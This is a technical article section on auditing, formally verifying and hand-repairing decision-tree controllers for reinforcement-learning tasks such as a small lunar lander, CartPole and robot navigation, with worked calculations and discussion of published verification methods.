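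The first tree chose the same strategy as the controller 90% of the time. The second tree's temperature settings differed from the controller's by 0.78 °C on average. When Stieger kept the original controller's nine most important readings and fixed the other 28 at their averages, the controller still chose the same strategy 97% of the time. But Stieger had no access to the environment, so these figures compare decisions on recorded states and don't show how warm the rooms would get if the simplified version were used.

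### Auditing the logs

A tree makes logs easy to audit because every step belongs to one leaf. The simplest check compares how often the controller reaches each leaf in operation with how often it reached that leaf in the acceptance tests it had to pass before use.

Visit rates can reveal a problem before anything fails. During the slow part of the four-leaf lander's descent, gravity adds 2 m/s each second, and the engine has to cancel this. If firing the engine slows the craft by a net b m/s each second, the engine fires for 2/(2 + b) of the time, which is 40% when b is 3. If the engine loses a fifth of its thrust, b falls to 2 and the share rises to 50%. The craft still lands safely, and crashes begin only when b falls to about 1.4, so an engineer who notices the change in the log has time to repair the engine.

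For rarely used leaves, counting episodes is better than counting steps, because one unusual landing can produce many steps in the same leaf. Suppose a leaf was used in 2 of 1,000 test landings and in 9 of 500 landings in operation. If nothing had changed, each of these 11 landings would have a one-in-three chance of being among the 500, and the chance of nine or more being among them would be about 1 in 730. In a tree with 32 leaves, some leaf will look unusual by chance fairly often, so a warning limit of about 1 in 640 per leaf is safer than the usual 1 in 20, and the leaf in this example would still trigger a warning.

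A second check looks for states outside the range covered in training. The outermost leaves of a tree have no outer limit, so the tree gives an action for any state without warning that it is unfamiliar. Comparing each reading with its lowest and highest training values misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary readings. For example, when the small lander starts from rest, it passes through 20 m and through 1 m/s, but never both at once. Storing the lowest and highest values separately for each leaf catches more of these combinations. The leaf that fires above 12 m accepts any speed over 6 m/s, but in normal descents speeds at that leaf never exceed 6.2 m/s, so 7 m/s should raise an alarm.

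For a distilled tree, the log can also show how often the tree disagrees with its teacher. A change in this rate is more informative than the disagreement itself, which is not always a fault. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree, for example, did much better than its teacher. If the rate rises from 5% in the acceptance tests to 20% in operation, the controller is probably entering states where the tree copies its teacher less well.

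### Odd rules that work and sensible rules that fail

The Pong program has a rule that looks like a sign error. When the ball is on the far side and the opponent is near the top of the screen, the program moves its paddle down, away from the ball. Other rules move the paddle towards the ball as it comes back. The program wins comfortably, so reversing the rule's direction could easily make the program play worse.

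The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the root threshold of the four-leaf example were 6 m instead of 12 m. Starting from rest, the craft would reach 6.00 m at 6 m/s, begin to brake, use all four leaves and land at about 1 m/s. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the tree or in the log of this run.

But a craft that starts at 0.2 m/s coasts for one more step, as it did with the original threshold. It now begins to brake at 5.40 m and 6.2 m/s, which is too late, and hits the ground at 2.5 m/s.

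## Proving that the tree is safe

With its root threshold at 6 m, the small lander touches down gently when it starts from rest but crashes when it starts at 0.2 m/s. A tester finds that crash only by trying a start that causes it. A proof covers the whole range of permitted starts, but it requires equations for the craft's physics and applies to the real craft only as far as those equations are accurate.

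### What a proof needs

Besides the tree, a verifier (a program that searches for a proof) needs four inputs. For the four-leaf example they are:

- the start states, which are all states at 30 m with a speed from 0 to 4 m/s;
- a model of the dynamics, here the two formulas for coasting and firing;
- the unsafe states, here touching the ground at more than 2 m/s;
- a horizon, which is the number of steps the proof covers.

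A set of goal states can replace the unsafe ones. Write s_t for the state after t steps and n for the horizon. The two kinds of property are then:

- staying safe: for every start and every t ≤ n, s_t is in the safe set;
- reaching a goal: for every start there is some t ≤ n at which s_t is in the goal set.

To land safely, a craft must always avoid error states and eventually reach the goal. A craft that hovers at 20 m until time runs out meets only the first requirement. Temporal logic, a notation that Manganaris and colleagues explain in their survey, expresses the two requirements with the operators "always" and "eventually". *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) calls the combination a reach-avoid problem, in which every run must reach the goal without entering an error state.

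Some properties concern a single decision and can be proved without modelling the physics. For example, the small lander never fires at 1 m/s or less, because one of its two firing leaves requires a speed above 6 m/s and the other a speed above 1 m/s. The same check works for any axis-aligned tree, because each leaf covers a box of states and the region where the tree picks a forbidden action is a list of these boxes. For neural networks, even single-decision properties are hard to prove, and most of the tools in Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, deal with these properties. Some of the tools map the region where a network picks a forbidden action. On LunarLander, one of them covered 75% of that region in 85 seconds.

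Bastani and colleagues used the boxes to calculate how far the readings can shift before the action changes. The small lander coasts at 13 m and 5 m/s, but would fire if it were 1 m lower or just over 1 m/s faster, so the smallest shift that changes its action is 1. For a Pong tree with 769 nodes, the calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to check a network on four of the same states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The calculation treats a metre and a metre per second as equal, so LunarLander's readings need converting first.

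A craft can crash even after taking the right action, as happens at 10 m and 8.5 m/s. Proving that it lands safely therefore requires accounting for its dynamics.

### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis follows all the states the craft could be in, one step at a time. If S_i is the set of possible states after i steps, π the policy and f the model of the dynamics, the next set is

S_{i+1} = { f(s, π(s)) : s in S_i }.

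The set contains infinitely many states, so a computer can't work through them singly. But a tree takes the same action throughout a leaf region, so the verifier can cut the set along the leaf boundaries, apply one action to each piece and collect the results:

S_{i+1} = f(S_i ∩ R₁, a₁) ∪ … ∪ f(S_i ∩ R_L, a_L),

where R_j is the region of leaf j, a_j is its action and L is the number of leaves.

Suppose the small lander is at a height between 11.9 and 12.3 m, falling at 5.8 to 6.1 m/s. This box of possible states overlaps three leaf regions, so it splits into three pieces.

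| Height before (m) | Speed before (m/s) | Action | Height after (m) | Speed after (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 to 12.3 | 5.8 to 6.0 | coast | 11.39 to 11.71 | 6.0 to 6.2 |
| 12.0 to 12.3 | 6.0 to 6.1 | fire | 11.405 to 11.715 | 5.7 to 5.8 |
| 11.9 to 12.0 | 5.8 to 6.1 | fire | 11.305 to 11.435 | 5.5 to 5.8 |

The lowest height in the first row comes from the lowest starting height and the highest speed, which give 12 − 0.1 × 6.0 − 0.01 = 11.39 m. The highest comes from the highest starting height and the lowest speed.

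The new boxes are slightly too large. In the first row, a craft that ends at 6.0 m/s began at 5.8 m/s, so it can't be lower than 12 − 0.58 − 0.01 = 11.41 m. No craft from that row can reach the corner of the box at 11.39 m and 6.0 m/s. Engineers call such an enlarged set an over-approximation.

The computation grows as the boxes split. A tree with L leaves can cut each box into as many as L pieces at each step, which allows Lⁿ boxes after n steps. The actual number is usually much smaller because a small box crosses few thresholds. The three pieces in the table are all below 12 m and faster than 1 m/s, so they won't split for about 15 more steps, until their speeds approach 1 m/s. But even if the number of boxes doubles only every ten steps, there are about a million after 200 steps. If it doubles every five steps, there are about a trillion.

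An alternative is to write the whole run as one large formula, with a copy of the policy for every step, and let a solver search for a bad run. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two approaches and finds that working in short stretches is often more tractable, but that the errors in each set carry over to the next and can make the result too pessimistic.

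### A proof on paper

The four-leaf tree is simple enough to prove safe by hand, for every permitted start and with no time limit.

Above 12 m, the coasting limit keeps the speed to at most 6.2 m/s. The craft therefore falls at most 0.61 m in the step that takes it below 12 m, so it is still above 11.39 m at the next reading.

Below 12 m, the engine fires as long as the speed is above 1 m/s. The last step of this braking leaves the speed above 0.7 m/s, so the braking distance is at most

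(6.2² − 0.7²) / (2 × 3) = 6.33 m,

and the craft is still more than 5 m up when it ends.

From then on, the speed stays between 0.7 and 1.2 m/s. At 1 m/s or less the craft coasts and gains 0.2 m/s, and above 1 m/s it fires and loses 0.3 m/s. The craft therefore keeps descending and touches down at no more than 1.2 m/s. A condition like this, which remains true once it is met, is called an invariant. An invariant lets a proof cover unlimited time without following every step.

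With the root threshold at 6 m, the same argument fails because the first reading below the threshold can be as low as 5.39 m, but slowing from 6.2 to 2 m/s takes 5.74 m. The problem case is a craft that is just above 6 m, moving at 6 m/s, and coasts for one more step. The start at 0.2 m/s leads to that state.

### VIPER's proofs

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that a verifier can handle, and in 2018 they proved properties of several such trees. They used Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If no run can satisfy the equations describing the tree and its environment while violating a property, that property is proved.

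Their cart-pole controller had to move a cart to the right without letting its pole fall. Each of the four readings could start anywhere within 0.05 of zero. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that, under a linear approximation of the dynamics, the pole stays up for ten steps from any of these starts. At the usual 50 steps per second, that covers the first fifth of a second of a 200-step episode, which lasts four seconds.

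The second proof covers an unlimited number of steps in a toy version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent and the ball never loses speed. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Each return puts the game back in one of its starting states, so the same argument applies again indefinitely.

The first attempt at a proof failed. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer one there. They reran the verifier and proved that the edited tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also removed the fault. Every check took less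 than five seconds. The original neural network didn't fail from that starting position, but the researchers couldn't check whether it failed from others.

They also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles at its balance point rather than just staying up. A tree distilled from a network had a perfect score but wasn't stable. They distilled another tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, from a classical controller and proved that the pole settles from every start with all readings within 0.03 of balance. This proof also relies on an approximation of the dynamics, though a more accurate one.

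### Continuous time and tree ensembles

These step-by-step proofs check the state only when the controller reads it. That is enough for the small lander, because its speed between two readings always lies between the speeds at those readings. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a small drone that must stay in a corridor. It can leave the corridor after one reading and be back inside by the next, so a proof about the readings would miss the violation.

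Their method encloses all the states the system passes through between readings, then cuts the set along the tree's thresholds when the next reading is due. The slides by Schilling and colleagues illustrate the set-up with a cart-pole tree of three leaves, where θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, and the action is a push in the negative or positive direction:

```
if θ <= -0.014:      -1
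elif ω <= -0.201:    -1
else:                +1
```

The tree picks a new action every 0.02 s, and differential equations describe the motion in between.

Verifiers for neural networks don't carry over easily to decision-tree policies. A network that controls a continuous action usually gives similar actions in similar states, so states that start close together tend to stay close. A tree can push nearby states in opposite directions if they fall on either side of a threshold. Schilling and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is undecidable for unlimited time, even with the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can solve every case. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

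Individual cases can still be manageable. If the newest sets all lie inside earlier ones, the system can't reach any new states, so the proof covers unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues report such proofs for some of their benchmarks.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) covers policies that add up the outputs of many trees. Predicate abstraction groups states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For the small lander, these might be whether it is above 12 m and whether it is falling faster than 2 m/s. The verifier links one group to another if the policy can take some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of links leads from the starting states to a crash, the policy is safe for unlimited time.

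A chain that leads to a crash may not correspond to any real run. The group "at or below 12 m and faster than 2 m/s" includes a craft at 11.5 m, which has room to brake, and one at 0.1 m, which may not. The verifier then adds a question that separates such cases and tries again.

Jain and colleagues found the links with Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which was far faster than general solvers on all but the smallest problems. Their ensembles performed about as well as the neural networks they had learned from and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. A policy can therefore be easier to verify than a network and still be too complicated for a person to read.

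### Near-perfect scores without a proof

More recent proofs for single trees cover many more steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies the set recursion to axis-aligned trees and reduces the work by discarding any box that lies inside another with the same action. This loses nothing because the larger box already covers every state in the smaller one.

They first trained a range of CartPole trees and picked six that averaged at least 490 of 500 points over 30 episodes. Three came from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, the method that keeps a tree hard during training. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, even though a high score should be good evidence of safety in CartPole, which gives a reward for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. For one tree, the proof covered only 27 steps. All six would have passed a ten-step proof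 like VIPER's.

König and colleagues also found actual failures in two of the six trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a start. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 25 million runs, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n bound. The other tree was unsafe even though it was short and readable, with only three levels of tests.

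A failure rate of 12 in 100 million may be acceptable for a craft or cart that will run a few thousand times in its life. But the engineer would have to know the rate to judge that, and ordinary testing can't measure one that low.

### Retraining from counterexamples

When a proof fails, VESPA uses the counterexamples as training material:

1. Run the verifier until some set of states breaks the rule.
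2. Trace that set back through its recorded actions, ten steps in CartPole, to find where the trouble began.
3. Continue training the tree, starting half of the episodes from these earlier states and half from ordinary starts.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it if its proof reaches at least as far as the old one.
5. Repeat for up to 11 rounds.

Tracing back is necessary because a controller can't learn to avoid a crash that is already certain. Ten steps before its bad touchdown, the small lander with its root at 6 m is at 3.7 m and falling at 5.3 m/s, too fast to survive even with the engine on. Fourteen steps before, it is at 6.01 m and falling at 6 m/s, and firing instead of coasting would still save it. König and colleagues tried tracing back 2 to 14 steps and chose 10 for CartPole. On MountainCarContinuous, where the car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps, they traced back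 all 200, because a failure to arrive shows up only at the end.

They compared VESPA with the same procedure using only ordinary starts:

| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average proved steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: full proofs | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
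| MountainCarContinuous: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, training from counterexamples reached the same result in two rounds as ordinary training did in ten. After three rounds it was ahead in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in five. The final figures are minimums because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. No run ended with a proof for all 200 steps.

The drop in return to 423 is substantial, but it wasn't spread evenly across the trees. The median return was still 492, so most trees kept nearly all their points and a minority lost a great deal. König and colleagues suspect this happened because episodes in the additional training ended by step 200, while the score is measured over 500 steps. A cart that drifts slowly towards the edge could look fine for 200 steps and fail later.

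In MountainCarContinuous, the proofs were complete and returns were higher, but the evidence that the counterexamples helped was weaker. Both versions ended with a proof in 42 of the 60 pairs. VESPA alone succeeded in 11 pairs and ordinary training alone in four. If counterexamples made no difference, the 15 pairs with only one success would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. The runs also began from only six distinct trees.

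The task is also easier to verify than CartPole. The car always starts at rest, so only its starting position varies, and the verifier could divide that range into 16,384 short intervals. In CartPole, all four readings vary at the start. Dividing each range into 11 intervals gives almost as many boxes, but each box is still fairly wide.

### Safe verdicts and false alarms

A safe verdict is a proof because every approximation enlarges the set. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true one. König and colleagues also round each number outwards, so that rounding errors can't cause the check to miss an unsafe state. An unsafe verdict doesn't prove that the tree is unsafe, because the unsafe states may all lie in the part of the set that the approximations added.

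The small lander shows how this happens. After one second of coasting, a craft that started at rest is at 29 m and 2 m/s, and one that started at 4 m/s is at 25 m and 6 m/s. All other starts lead to states on the straight line between these two. A box that contains this line must include every combination of heights from 25 to 29 m and speeds from 2 to 6 m/s. If a rule forbids speeds above 5 m/s at heights above 28 m, the verifier reports a violation, although every craft above 28 m at that moment is moving slower than 3 m/s.

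Dividing the start speeds into four equal ranges removes this false alarm, because each box is then only 1 m by 1 m/s. The verifier can also use zonotopes, shapes built from a centre and a list of directions. A zonotope can represent the slanted line exactly, but a piece cut off at a threshold is generally not a zonotope, so the cuts become inexact instead. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where position and speed are closely linked.

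They also measured how often the alarms were false. On MountainCarContinuous, 98.6% of the start intervals without a proof contained a start that really failed. On CartPole, however, they divided the starts behind the first reported violation into 16 smaller boxes, and in 16 of 21 cases the proof then got past the step where the violation had been reported. Those 16 cases had no real violation at that step, though they might have one later. The number of proved steps therefore depends partly on how easy a tree is to analyse, and some of VESPA's gain on CartPole may come from trees that split the sets less.

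An engineer can run a counterexample in the simulator, and a crash confirms that the fault is real. If the craft lands instead, repeating the check with smaller start boxes may show whether there is a fault.

A safe verdict applies only to the tree, model and horizon that the verifier used. The proof for the small lander assumes a net braking of 3 m/s each second and a tree that tests "h > 12". It doesn't cover a weaker engine or code that tests "h >= 12" instead.

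### Proving and explaining a shield

Another approach is to put a filter, called a shield, between the controller and the machine. The shield blocks actions that are too risky, so the guarantee comes from the shield and the controller can remain a neural network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to show people what a shield is doing.

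They start with a finite model of the environment. For every state and action, they calculate the probability of breaking a safety rule if the controller takes that action once and the safest available actions afterwards. They then sort the states into four classes, which the small lander can illustrate:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | every action is acceptable | 10 m, 5 m/s |
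| Critical | some actions are acceptable | 10 m, 7.9 m/s; the engine must fire |
| Dangerous | no action is acceptable, but nothing has gone wrong yet | 10 m, 8.5 m/s |
| Unsafe | the rule is already broken | after a touchdown at 3.5 m/s |

One tree assigns a state to its class, and a second shows which actions the shield allows there. If someone asks why an action is blocked, the method produces a third tree of likely bad outcomes. In a game on a slippery grid, this tree showed that moving north from one square leads into a hole with a probability of at least 0.08, above the permitted 0.075.

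The shield for a three-lane motorway was a table with 232,216 entries, but a single tree for it had only 555 nodes. The tree of classes had 57 nodes, and the trees of permitted actions averaged 45. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by size and have not yet tested whether people understand these trees. Their method also needs a finite model, which LunarLander doesn't provide.

### LunarLander

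There appears to be no published proof that any LunarLander controller, tree or network, lands safely. The nearest result concerns a neural network with memory. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, checked whether the craft's tilt stays below 6°, 9° or 18° at each of the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second of flight, allowing for wind. The network received only five readings, none of them speeds, and the researchers replaced the nonlinear parts of the dynamics with piecewise-linear approximations. Checking the first step took at most a tenth of a second, but checking the tenth took between 396 and 553 seconds.

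Other work on the task has different aims. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a safe region bounded by the ground and the edges of the view, with a rectangular target inside it. But its controller learns to reach the target through training, and the target restricts only position, so a craft could enter it at a dangerous speed. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) applies reachability to a network that lands a rocket in a related simulator, but it follows sets of states through the network to find and repair bad outputs. Marzari and colleagues include LunarLander in their comparison of tools, but only for single decisions with noisy sensors, and they note that no standard benchmarks exist for proofs over many steps.

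One obstacle is that the best LunarLander trees are poorly suited to the verifiers by Schilling and colleagues and by König and colleagues, which are designed for axis-aligned tests. These trees are either oblique, so their leaf regions are not boxes, or can have so many leaves that the sets would split very quickly. The small axis-aligned trees would suit the verifiers best, but they mostly crash the lander, so verification would only confirm that they are unsafe.

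LunarLander's eight readings are another obstacle to a proof. CartPole has only four, and VESPA still ran out of memory on it after fewer than 100 steps on average, using a data-centre GPU. A LunarLander episode usually lasts for hundreds of steps.

Ground contact is even harder to verify. The simulator's physics engine computes the collisions between the ground and two hinged legs, so no short formula gives the next state. The eight readings don't include the angles of the legs or the shape of the ground, so two craft with identical readings can bounce differently, and a verifier would have to allow for every possible bounce.

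A safety proof can handle random forces if they have known limits. Suppose the small lander's net braking can change at every step, anywhere between 1.6 and 3 m/s². Slowing from 6.2 to 2 m/s then takes at most 10.76 m, which fits into the roughly 11.4 m available, so the tree is still provably safe. A proof could treat LunarLander's wind and uneven thrust as ranges in the same way. But it would have to assume that they always push in the worst direction, and perhaps no controller could land under that assumption.

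A proof about probabilities might be more useful there. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the grouping method to such proofs for neural networks. The same could probably be done for trees, because Jain and colleagues have already adapted the version without probabilities for trees.

Proving safety only down to a point just above the ground looks more practical than proving it for the whole landing. An engineer could write equations for free flight alone and try to prove that the craft always arrives 1 unit above the pad, upright and falling at less than 1 unit/s. The engineer would still need to test the touchdown.

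## Changing thresholds, actions and branches by hand

When a test, a log or a failed proof exposes a fault, an engineer can often repair the tree without retraining it. The change may take seconds, but it takes longer to find the right rule and to check that the new tree can still do everything the old one could.

### The procedure

1. Turn the fault into a number with a target. "Takes too long to land" becomes "takes 12.4 s from rest and should take less than 9 s".
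2. Replay a run that shows the fault as a sequence of leaves, and find the decision that led to it.
3. Choose the smallest change that could reach the target. The options are to move a threshold, change a leaf's action, test a different reading or add a branch.
4. Write down which states will get a different action, and how the craft should behave as a result.
5. Run the old and new trees on the cases that showed the fault, then on every earlier test.
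6. Save the new tree as a new version with the reason and the results, and keep the old one.

In step 2, the leaf active when the fault appears is often not its cause. The four-leaf lander spends the last 6.2 s of its descent alternating between its two lower leaves at about 1 m/s. Both leaves' actions suit a craft near the ground. The slow part lasts so long because the root makes the craft start braking at 12 m.

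Step 4 is easy to skip, but the prediction is a useful check. If the new tree reaches the target in a way the engineer didn't expect, the engineer has misread either the tree or the dynamics, and the next edit will probably go wrong.

### Which states a change affects

Suppose a node tests reading j against a threshold φ, and an engineer lowers the threshold to φ′. The states that now take the other branch are

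{ s in R : φ′ < s_j ≤ φ },

where R is the set of states that reach the node. Their action changes only if the two branches disagree about them. At the root, R is the whole state space. Just above a leaf it is a small box, so the same shift usually moves far fewer states.

| Change | States that can get a different action |
|---|---|
| Action of a leaf | all states in the leaf's box |
| Threshold just above two leaves | states in those two boxes with a reading between the old and new thresholds |
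| Threshold at the root | all states with a reading between the old and new thresholds |
| Reading that a node tests | all states at the node for which the old and new tests disagree |
| New test inside a leaf | the part of the leaf's box where the new action applies |
| New test above the root | every state that meets its condition, whatever the rest of the tree would do |

Changing a leaf's action is the shortest edit to write, but it affects every state in the leaf's box. If the lander's third leaf (up to 12 m, up to 1 m/s) fired instead of coasting, the engine would never switch off below 12 m. The craft would brake to a standstill, climb back above 12 m, fall again and never land.

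A large change to the root threshold has another drawback in trees fitted by CART. CART chooses the tests on each side of the root using only the examples that fall on that side, so states that switch sides are then handled by rules fitted without any examples from their region.

The size of the region an edit affects doesn't show how much the behaviour will change, because the craft may rarely go there. Lowering the four-leaf tree's root threshold from 12 m to 7 m changes the action at heights between 7 and 12 m and speeds between 1 and 6 m/s. Raising the lower speed limit from 1 to 1.5 m/s affects only a strip 0.5 m/s wide. But in the logged descent from rest, the root edit changes the action at 12 of 124 steps and the speed-limit edit changes it at 27, because the craft spends half its time near 1 m/s. This count takes a few lines of code, but it measures only the first effect of an edit,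 since the craft follows a new path after the first changed action.

### Working out a threshold

The target from step 1 is a descent from rest in less than 9 s. The touchdown speed must also be at most 2 m/s from every permitted start.

Raising the lower speed limit is the less drastic edit, but it doesn't shorten the descent enough. One step of coasting adds 0.2 m/s, so the limit can't go above 1.8 m/s without risking a touchdown above 2 m/s. Even at 1.8 m/s, the descent takes about 9.5 s. The remaining option is to lower the root threshold, so we need to find how low it can go.

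A simple calculation ignores the 0.1 s between readings. The craft arrives at 6 m/s, has to slow to 2 m/s, and has a net braking of 3 m/s each second, so it needs

(6² − 2²) / (2 × 3) = 5.33 m.

A threshold of 6 m seems to leave some room. But as the failed proof for that threshold showed, the craft can coast for one more step and begin braking as low as 5.39 m, at 6.2 m/s. It then reaches the ground at

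√(6.2² − 2 × 3 × 5.39) = 2.47 m/s,

which is a crash. The correct limit includes both the extra speed and the 0.61 m that the craft drops during that step:

(6.2² − 2²) / (2 × 3) + 0.61 = 6.35 m.

Rounding the threshold up to 7 m leaves a margin of 0.65 m. The craft now lands after 8.2 s, and the slow part of the descent shrinks from 6.2 s to 1.2 s. The paper proof for the original tree still works with the new threshold. Braking begins no lower than 6.39 m and takes at most 6.33 m, so the craft is still at least 6 cm up when braking ends, and it touches down at no more than 1.2 m/s.

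The old threshold was wasteful, but it protected the craft against faults. The last two columns show the largest fault of each kind that the craft can tolerate, if no other fault is present, and still land safely from every permitted start.

| Root threshold | Time from rest | Highest touchdown speed | Altimeter reading too high by | Loss of engine thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 12.4 s | 1.2 m/s | 5.65 m | 30% |
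| 10 m | 10.7 s | 1.2 m/s | 3.65 m | 23% |
| 7 m | 8.2 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.65 m | 6% |
| 6 m | 7.4 s | about 2.5 m/s | none | none |

For a craft with a working engine and a good altimeter, 7 m is a reasonable choice, but the tree doesn't show what the edit makes worse.

### Robots that swerved and froze

The four-leaf lander has one threshold worth moving, but in a distilled tree hundreds of leaves can cause the same fault, and finding them by eye is tedious. For *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) wrote short programs that find such leaves and change them by a fixed rule. A person still decides what counts as a fault and what should replace the bad action.

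Their robot drives to a goal among obstacles and pedestrians. Its tree, distilled with a modified VIPER, takes 213 inputs. For each of 70 grid cells around the robot, 210 of these inputs show whether the laser scanner detects something there at three successive moments. Two more give the goal's position, and one gives the previous action. The robot has six actions, including "no movement".

One fault was freezing, where the robot stops in front of an obstacle and stays there. The program finds the responsible leaves without running the robot:

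1. Take every leaf whose action is to stop.
2. From the limits on its path, count the grid cells in which something moves between the three moments.
3. If the count is below a set tolerance, put the leaf on the list, because the obstacles there may be standing still.
4. Replace "stop" with a turn on the spot, to the left if most obstacles are on the right and otherwise to the right.

A single leaf can cover both still and moving obstacles. The program treats such a leaf as a freezing risk if a cell's limits are the same at all three moments. The robot will therefore also turn in some states where it would be better to wait for a pedestrian to pass.

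The other main fault was oscillation, where the robot swerves back and forth while rounding an obstacle. This can't be seen in any single leaf, so the program runs the tree for 20 episodes, continually checking the last five steps. Whenever those steps form a swerve, it records the leaves and states involved. The general method then splits each of these leaves with the test that best separates the swerving states from the others, and gives the swerving side a slower action. The published experiment used a setting that skips the split and gives the whole leaf a slower action. None of the original six actions was slow enough, so the researchers added four slower ones.

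The program found 11 nodes to change. Roth and his co-authors tested the result on an obstacle layout that was not used to train any of the policies.

| Policy | Reward per step | Runs with a crash | Runs with oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 0.226 | 0% | 100% |
| Tree before editing | −0.276 | 67% | 95% |
| Tree after editing | 0.241 | 4% | 6% |

The drop in crashes is the larger gain, although the edit wasn't meant to reduce them. Roth and colleagues don't explain the drop, but slower turns probably gave the robot more time to react. The edited tree also earned slightly more reward than its teacher, because the reward penalises swerving and the teacher swerved in every run. But the edited tree sometimes crashed and the teacher never did, so an engineer who cares mainly about collisions would prefer the teacher.

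Two other edits in the same paper had more mixed results. In a different tree, the freezing fix changed 30 of 621 nodes and cut freezing from 28% to zero. In a simulated warehouse, where the robot follows a person, a third program looked for leaves that might leave the robot standing in the person's way. It changed 381 of 1,559 nodes, too many to count as a local repair. Blocking fell from 0.7 to 0 in a column labelled as a percentage, while the average path grew from 9.45 to 17.3. The researchers argue that people nearby may prefer a robot that takes a longer route. If the 0.7 is a percentage, though, the edit nearly doubled the robot's path length to remove a rare fault.

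*MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with new trees. The method distils a teacher from episodes in several scenarios instead of one, which gave smaller trees in the paper's tests, with 411 nodes instead of 2,651 in the obstacle task. Smaller and more faithful trees also needed fewer repairs, with 11 changes to stop oscillation in an MSVIPER tree compared with 31 in an ordinary VIPER tree.

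| Setting | Fault | Nodes in the tree | Nodes changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | freezing | 319 | 12 | 100% of trials | 5% |
| Indoor | oscillation | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |
| Outdoor | vibration | 17 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Outdoor | oscillation | 17 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

The 319-node tree was probably an ordinary VIPER tree, because the text describes one with the same sample size and says the best MSVIPER tree never froze.

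The indoor results are striking, but they cover only the faults that the edits targeted. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives collisions or reward after editing. This is a serious gap for the freezing fix, because getting a stationary robot moving again could cause collisions. The 2021 paper has the same gap, as it reports crashes after the oscillation fix but not after the freezing fix. It is unclear whether the unfrozen robots reached their goals or hit something on the way.

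The outdoor gains were only 9% and 17%. Vibration here is a weighted sum of how fast the robot rolled and pitched over the last four steps. In the first of two methods for reducing it, an engineer adds the same small amount to the threshold of every node that tests these angular velocities, then measures the vibration again. The engineer can try different amounts until the ride is smooth enough. Roll and pitch can be positive or negative, so adding the same amount everywhere moves some thresholds away from zero and others towards it. To make the robot react earlier in both directions, the engineer would have to treat the two signs differently. The second method is to replace actions with slower ones in whole groups of leaves.

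Roth and colleagues also propose two scores for comparing edits. If M₁ and M₂ are the fault measure before and after, N₁ is the number of nodes in the tree and N₊ is the number changed, the scores are

e_O = (|M₂ − M₁| / M₁) / N₊ and e_R = (|M₂ − M₁| / M₁) / (N₊ / N₁).

The first score is the relative improvement per changed node, which is 0.95 / 12 = 0.079 for the freezing edit. The second divides the relative improvement by the share of nodes changed, so it favours large trees. The indoor oscillation edit scores 122 and the freezing edit 25, mainly because the oscillation edit's tree has more than four times as many nodes. The published scores for outdoor vibration, −0.084 and 8.29, don't follow from these formulas, which give 0.094 and 1.6. Both formulas use the absolute difference, so they can't give a negative score, and an edit that makes the fault worse can score as well as one that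 reduces it. The raw values before and after an edit are more useful.

### Correcting leaves against a written rule

If an action breaks a known rule, the leaf boxes are enough to find and fix the fault. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) does this for heating and cooling controllers in a simulated five-zone building. The tree chooses a setpoint, the temperature that the heating or cooling should aim for. The rule requires the setpoint to be above the current temperature when a room is colder than its comfort range, and below the current temperature when the room is too warm.

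Their program works out each leaf's box and checks the leaf's setpoint against the rule. If the setpoint fails, the program replaces it with the middle of the comfort range. That value is above every temperature that is too cold and below every one that is too warm, so the edited leaf satisfies the rule throughout its box. The program corrected 88 of the 1,646 leaves in the Tucson tree, all for rooms that were too cold, and none in the Pittsburgh tree.

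As printed, the pseudocode checks only leaves whose box lies entirely outside the comfort range. If comfort begins at 20 °C, it skips a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C. Such a leaf also needs checking, and if it fails, splitting it at 20 °C limits the correction to temperatures below 20 °C.

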